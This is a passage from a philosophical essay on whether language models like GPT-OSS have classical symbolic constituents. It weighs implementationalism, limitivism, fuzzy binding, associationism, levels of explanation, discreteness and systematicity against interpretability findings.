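Researchers can agree about what a network's vectors contain and still disagree about what kind of system the network is. GPT-OSS's vectors closely fit a sum of filler-role pairs, and changing one pair usually has the predicted effect. This could mean that GPT-OSS is a symbol system made of vectors, a rough approximation to one, or a system with a kind of constituent that Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't consider. The structure could also matter less than it seems to, because a system with structured representations might still move from one to the next by association alone.

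### An implemented symbol system

Implementationalists hold that a network can succeed at symbolic tasks only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues attribute this view to Fodor and Pylyshyn and to Gary Marcus. The claim was made before anyone could look inside these networks, and several findings fit it well. For example, Wu and colleagues' transformer had no built-in variables, but it developed something like an addressable memory when trained on short programs.

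The findings are harder to reconcile with eliminativism, the opposing view that successful networks let us remove symbols from theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues quote a 2010 paper by James McClelland and others that calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", but a symbolic description of GPT-OSS proved more useful than that. It let researchers move an adjective from the object to the subject purely by editing vectors, and predict the new output correctly almost every time.

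Recent defenders of the language of thought also lean towards implementationalism. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors doubt that structured representations could do anything unless computations operated on them. Gottlieb and colleagues infer that someone with this view of inference should treat a network as an account of how a physical system can manipulate symbols by rules, rather than as an alternative to such rules.

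Implementationalism has trouble defending the claim that networks succeed only by implementing a symbol system. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied add numbers using a collection of rough heuristics, without carrying, and usually get the right answer. A defender can reply that sums of this size don't require a symbol system, since a large enough lookup table could handle them. That may be true, but if every success without symbols is taken to show that the task didn't need them, no finding could count against the view. Implementationalists therefore need to say in advance which tasks require symbols.

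### Symbols in the limit

Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, says that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, think this view is the most likely to be correct.

About a tenth of the researchers' edits to GPT-OSS failed. They argue that a true symbol system would treat its symbols the same way every time, so the edits should always have worked. But each edit relies on a fitted equation's estimate of a filler-role pair, and a slightly wrong estimate could make the edit fail even in a network that handles symbols exactly. Nearly all the edits to the small letter networks worked, so the method can be very accurate, but those networks had far fewer roles to estimate. Making equally complicated edits in a network known to use exact tensor products would show how many failures come from the method.

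The other reason comes from the full-stop experiments. The reader reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's real vectors but 96% from the equation's idealised versions, even though it had trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues argue that it must have learned to rely on a filler-role structure that the real vectors realise imperfectly.

Noise alone could produce this gap. Someone who learned to read from smudged pages would probably find clean print easier. But GPT-OSS's weights are fixed, so apart from tiny rounding differences, it computes the same vector every time it reads the same sentence. "Noise" here can't mean random variation, like static on a telephone line. It has to mean whatever remains when one subtracts the idealised vector from the real one, and this leftover could contain several things:

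- effects of particular combinations of words;
- information about something other than word order, such as what the next sentence is likely to be about;
- gaps where the real vector has lost a word that the idealised one still contains.

All of these could make the real vectors harder to read. The gap therefore shows that the vectors are not clean sums of fillers and roles, but it doesn't show that the deviations are errors. McCoy and colleagues doubt that the deviations are merely noise, and suggest they may help networks combine rule-like processing with the statistical processing that language also requires.

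A further test would be to add one sentence's leftover to another sentence's idealised vector. If the reader's score fell well below 71%, each leftover must have contained information that helped the reader with the sentence it came from. If the score stayed well above 71%, much of the original gap probably came from words that the real vectors had lost. A score close to 71% would suggest that the leftovers mostly interfere with reading, though the other two effects could also cancel each other out.

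McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with idealised ones in six tasks, and the information the idealised vectors left out made little difference to the model's accuracy. But those tasks were so regular that any benefit from non-symbolic information would be unlikely to show up, so predicting ordinary text would be a better test.

Limitivists also need to say which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues list several candidates, including unlimited training, unlimited network size, unlimited numerical precision and zero noise, and don't choose between them. Li and Webb's experiments with a small vocabulary give some support to unlimited training, because their main network developed an abstract code only after long training. The same experiments count against unlimited size, because a much smaller network had such a code as soon as it became accurate. Until limitivists specify a limit,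 almost any imperfect match between a network and a symbol system will seem to support them.

### Fuzzy binding

Raphaël Millière thinks that transformers have a form of compositional structure that is not classical. His position has changed somewhat. In the slides for his 2022 talk, he concluded that "Compositionality does not require constituent structure". A network could use its representations of "red" and "cube" to produce a representation of a red cube that contains neither. It would need only suitable functions for combining representations. Attention heads could provide a "soft" version of variable binding by moving information into subspaces that act as memory.

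In the abstract of a later talk at the Australian National University, Millière argues that networks do compute over representations with constituent structure. He describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, that networks either lack this structure or merely implement a classical system, as a false choice. In his view, networks combine distributed vectors through "fuzzy variable binding" instead of joining discrete symbols.

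Part of this change is only in the wording. The 2022 slides define classical constituency to mean that the parts are present whenever the whole is, and the talk's title rejects only classical constituency. But in the later abstract, Millière accepts that a network can have constituents in some other sense. This is a real concession to the classical side, and it means he now has to explain what makes something a constituent if it isn't a separate part.

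The best evidence for fuzzy binding comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' long lists, where the position signal often led to a neighbouring fact. Classical variables don't usually take on their neighbours' values. But Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps in short texts worked almost every time, so binding isn't always fuzzy. A classicist could say that the models have ordinary binding with limited precision, and that the imprecision becomes noticeable only when there is a lot to keep track of.

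Millière's view is close to limitivism, but the two suggest different expectations about better models. If networks are approaching exact symbols, as limitivism holds, binding should become sharper as training improves. If fuzzy binding is useful in its own right, models might keep it even where they could do without it, perhaps because it lets them use several sources of evidence at once.

### Mere association

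Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they think only associatively. Their argument is mainly about how models move from one representation to another, rather than whether those representations are structured. Even if a model had the equivalent of whole sentences inside it, their structure might have no effect on which one followed which. Similarly, a person might think "the kettle is boiling" after "it's four o'clock" only because the two thoughts have often occurred together. A system that worked this way could have constituents that recur in different roles but no operations that depend on their form.

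Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can change a transition between two thoughts. Suppose someone gets sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and later learns that the fish was harmless and that poison on it was to blame. The smell may still make them feel sick. According to the theory Gottlieb and colleagues use, reasons don't weaken an association. Only extinction (repeatedly encountering the first item without the second) and counterconditioning (attaching the opposite value to the first item) do. They conclude that a transition is probably associative if nothing else can directly change it.

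They then go through four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **More training on text.** This works like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together.
- **Training on people's ratings.** This works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response.
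- **Changing a setting such as temperature**, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. This changes the output without targeting any particular transition.
- **Talking to it.** This looks like giving the model reasons, but its weights stay fixed during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues think a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be in its weights, so nothing it reads in a conversation can become a belief or a reason it acts on.

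This test seems to depend more on how a system learns than on how it works. Smolensky and colleagues compiled a transformer from a list of explicit rules. Its weights also stay fixed while it reads, and there would be the same four ways to change it. By this test, its transitions would probably be associative, although we know that it applies rules by form because its designers wrote those rules.

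The argument about conversation also relies on a narrow idea of belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs. When a model reads that Bob lives in Rome, its activations record this, and the model can use it to infer something else. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, swapping the tags on people or places reversed many of these inferences. That looks like a judgement guiding reasoning, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

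Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association, especially if it involves rules. For example, a model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 can correctly pair 4 with 9. Yang and colleagues' ABA experiments are a similar case and provide evidence about the steps inside the model. Gottlieb and colleagues also cite a 2023 study as evidence that transformers don't use variable binding, but later work, such as Wu and colleagues' experiments on chains of assignments, suggests that they do.

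Their distinction is still useful because it explains why finding constituents isn't enough. Some behaviour does look associative. Networks trained on data where each word always had the same role learned to recognise a rule from a single word, and language models sometimes accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. The evidence seems to show a mixture, and if so, the claim that language models think *only* by association is too strong.

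### Do symbols describe the problem or the mechanism?

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose to end the dispute by separating levels of explanation. They use the vision scientist David Marr's example of bird flight, which can be explained by the aerodynamics of lift or by how feathers, muscles and bones work together. Similarly, a grammar can describe the problem a speaker solves without describing the steps in the speaker's head. In their view, symbol systems are useful for describing the problems that people and networks solve, and neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds approximate the solutions.

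Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour no longer favours symbolic mechanisms. People produce new sentences, combine familiar ideas and learn quickly, and researchers used to take this as evidence for symbols in the mind. Networks now do similar things. About two thirds of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues also note that the circuits found inside language models are often brittle. For instance, the circuit that picks out an indirect object breaks when the syntax changes slightly. One would expect this if the symbolic rule described the task better than it described the mechanism.

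But separating the levels doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. *From Frege to chatGPT* describes a toy language, devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names, ten predicates and 100 simple sentences. One speaker might understand it by knowing what each name and predicate means and how to combine them. Another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both speakers solve the same problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know which of them a network resembles. Evans thought new words could reveal the difference. If both speakers learn one sentence containing a new name, only the first will understand the other sentences that contain it.

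Griffiths and colleagues think today's networks probably fall somewhere between implementing symbol systems and doing without them, and they call for more research on the networks' mechanisms to find out where.

A more modest way to separate the levels is to ask what a representation does inside the system, not how the system stores it. Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests take this approach, since a network can pass them whether it keeps a feature in one unit or spreads it over many. This approach would settle the dispute about tensor products in favour of constituents if later processing used those constituents. It would leave open which networks have constituents, since all five of Lovering and Pavlick's networks failed the causal test.

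### Must symbols be discrete?

Each mark on a classical machine's tape is either an A or a B, but a vector can lie anywhere between the vectors for cats and dogs. If symbols have to be discrete, then neither an approximate symbol system nor one with fuzzy binding is classical, even if it works well.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, includes discreteness in the definition of a classical language of thought, which has digital representations and digital computations. A nonclassical one has language-like representations that the system processes in some other way. Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out a classical language of thought in the brain. The best-supported alternative is the more limited claim that some neural representations mirror some of the structure of natural language, and that the processes operating on them respond to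 syntax but also to many other features.

Piccinini argues that facts about neurons can help show which algorithm the mind uses, against the common reply that neurons are only the hardware. Between the hardware and the algorithm is the architecture, which consists of the components that process representations and the way they are organised. An algorithm can run only on an architecture that supports its steps. For example, a procedure that depends on exact comparisons between symbols won't run reliably on components that can only make rough ones.

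Piccinini's argument is about brains, and its evidence doesn't carry over directly to language models. Language models run on digital computers, although this alone doesn't make their representations digital in the relevant sense, since digital computers can also simulate continuous systems. More importantly, language models read and write discrete tokens. To write each one, a model has to turn a graded internal state into one definite choice, which it can then read back. A model that writes out its reasoning therefore has something close to a Turing machine's tape, regardless of how it computes each token.

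The point about architecture does carry over, since the same component of a transformer can behave in a graded or a nearly discrete way. An attention head computes a weighted mixture across positions, but if one position matches far better than the rest, the mixture comes almost entirely from that position. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) makes a similar point about the functions that networks apply to their units. The output of one such function, the sigmoid, changes smoothly when the input is near zero but stays close to 0 or 1 when the input is strongly negative or positive.

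Boleda argues that language needs both discreteness and fuzziness. The subject "a student" takes "is", never "are", but "a group of students" can take either. No rule determines exactly when to use "fast" and when to use "swift". Boleda concludes that language models are good at language partly because they can be as discrete or as fuzzy as each part of it requires.

The evidence that networks use this flexibility is somewhat indirect. Boleda counts a network as near-symbolic when a small part of it has a causal role in a single linguistic construction. This shows that the mechanism is localised, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is discrete. A single unit could track something that varies by degrees, and a fully distributed tensor product could encode exact symbols without any unit having a separate function.

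It isn't clear that discreteness should be a requirement. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't mention it in either of their two claims in 1988, and they tolerated some variation in what a word contributes to different sentences. Discreteness provides reliability. In a digital circuit, a voltage that is slightly too low still counts as a 1, and the next component puts out a full-strength 1, so small errors disappear instead of building up.

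A network could get the same benefit from vectors if its layers corrected small deviations. Researchers could test this by shifting a filler's vector slightly towards another filler's and measuring whether the shift shrinks or grows in later layers. If it reliably shrinks, the network treats a range of vectors as the same symbol, much as a digital computer does with voltages. If it grows, the network should make errors on long chains of reasoning and deeply nested sentences even when it handles shorter or shallower ones correctly.

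### Must the architecture guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin wanted the architecture to guarantee systematicity. Even a perfect set of constituents in GPT-OSS wouldn't meet that standard, because the same architecture with different weights might not have those constituents.

The architecture allows systematic behaviour but doesn't ensure it. In Li and Webb's experiments, whether a network developed an abstract code depended largely on how varied its training data were. Prompts can also make a big difference. *From Frege to chatGPT* reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on new combinations of commands with a standard prompt, but 99.7% with newer prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.

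The same paper reports two objections to demanding a guarantee. Robert Hadley argued in 1997 that the demand is too strong, since even a classical system can be unsystematic, as Andreas's grammar illustrates. Chalmers argued in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks proves too much. It relies on basic features that all networks share, including networks that implement a classical system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn give no reason to exempt those networks. If the argument worked, even they couldn't be systematic, which nobody believes. A classicist might answer that the classical level provides the guarantee in such a network. But if a classical level built by an engineer can provide the guarantee, one that emerged in training should be able to as well.

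A more promising idea is that the guarantee comes from architecture and training together. If every network of a certain kind becomes systematic when its training data are varied enough, systematicity is no accident, even though the architecture alone doesn't ensure it. This is roughly the kind of explanation Chalmers thought connectionists still needed to give. Li and Webb provide part of it for simple patterns, where varied data had a consistent effect across several network designs. The effect may not hold more widely. Griffiths and colleagues point out that some networks trained on perfectly systematic data still didn't generalise systematically.

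Classicists have a good response to the appeal to data. All the successful networks that Griffiths and colleagues discuss learned from material that symbolic systems had produced, such as natural language, computer code, mathematics and artificial languages, so their systematicity may come from those systems. The networks might show how a learner can acquire a symbol system from others who already have one, without explaining how anyone came to have one in the first place.

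This objection concerns whether networks can explain where systematicity comes from, not whether they have it. A child who learns long division from a teacher still knows long division. Children also learn their language from people who already speak it, but they need far less data. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large language models. Networks trained on a child-sized amount do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, so people may have built-in tendencies that today's networks lack. That would support the classical account of human minds, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-OSS has constituents.

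*From Frege to chatGPT* raises the possibility that people have no general guarantee of systematicity either. We may combine ideas systematically only in areas for which evolution or earlier experience has prepared us. If so, Fodor and McLaughlin held networks to a standard that human minds don't meet.

### Is "mere implementation" a defect?

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought we could learn something about hardware, but nothing new about thought, from a network that implemented a classical system. *From Frege to chatGPT* gives reasons to disagree. A network trained to predict text starts without built-in rules or sensitivity to constituents, but training can give it the ability to learn compositionally from examples in its prompt. Even if the trained system were classical, this would suggest how a mind could acquire such a system without being born with it. It would also lead to predictions about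 people, such as which kinds of practice should help them generalise and where they should fail to generalise.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) add that a trained network may not have the basic operations that classical theorists expect. It might have something like "or" that works only for some topics, or that depends partly on what it connects. They tested language models on a task in which people learn a made-up word, such as "wudsy", from examples of coloured shapes. The word might mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object".

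Until then, the most successful models of how people do this task were programs that started with logical operators and searched for the most probable rule. Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behaviour at least as well without being given any operators. The language models also made different predictions from those programs about which rules a learner would infer, so they are unlikely to be implementing them. They could still be implementing another symbol system with different basic operations. In that case, examining them might reveal a classical theory that nobody had thought of, and it would be misleading to call them "mere" implementations.

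An exact neural implementation of a familiar symbol system could also be interesting. McCoy and colleagues point out that it might get only gradually worse under noise or damage that would make an ordinary program fail. It might also be much easier to learn. A small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only slightly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas changing one symbol in a program often stops it from working. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all this and still say that the theory of thought hadn't changed. But we would also need to explain how a mind could come to have a classical system, and their 1988 argument said little about that because it took the system as given.
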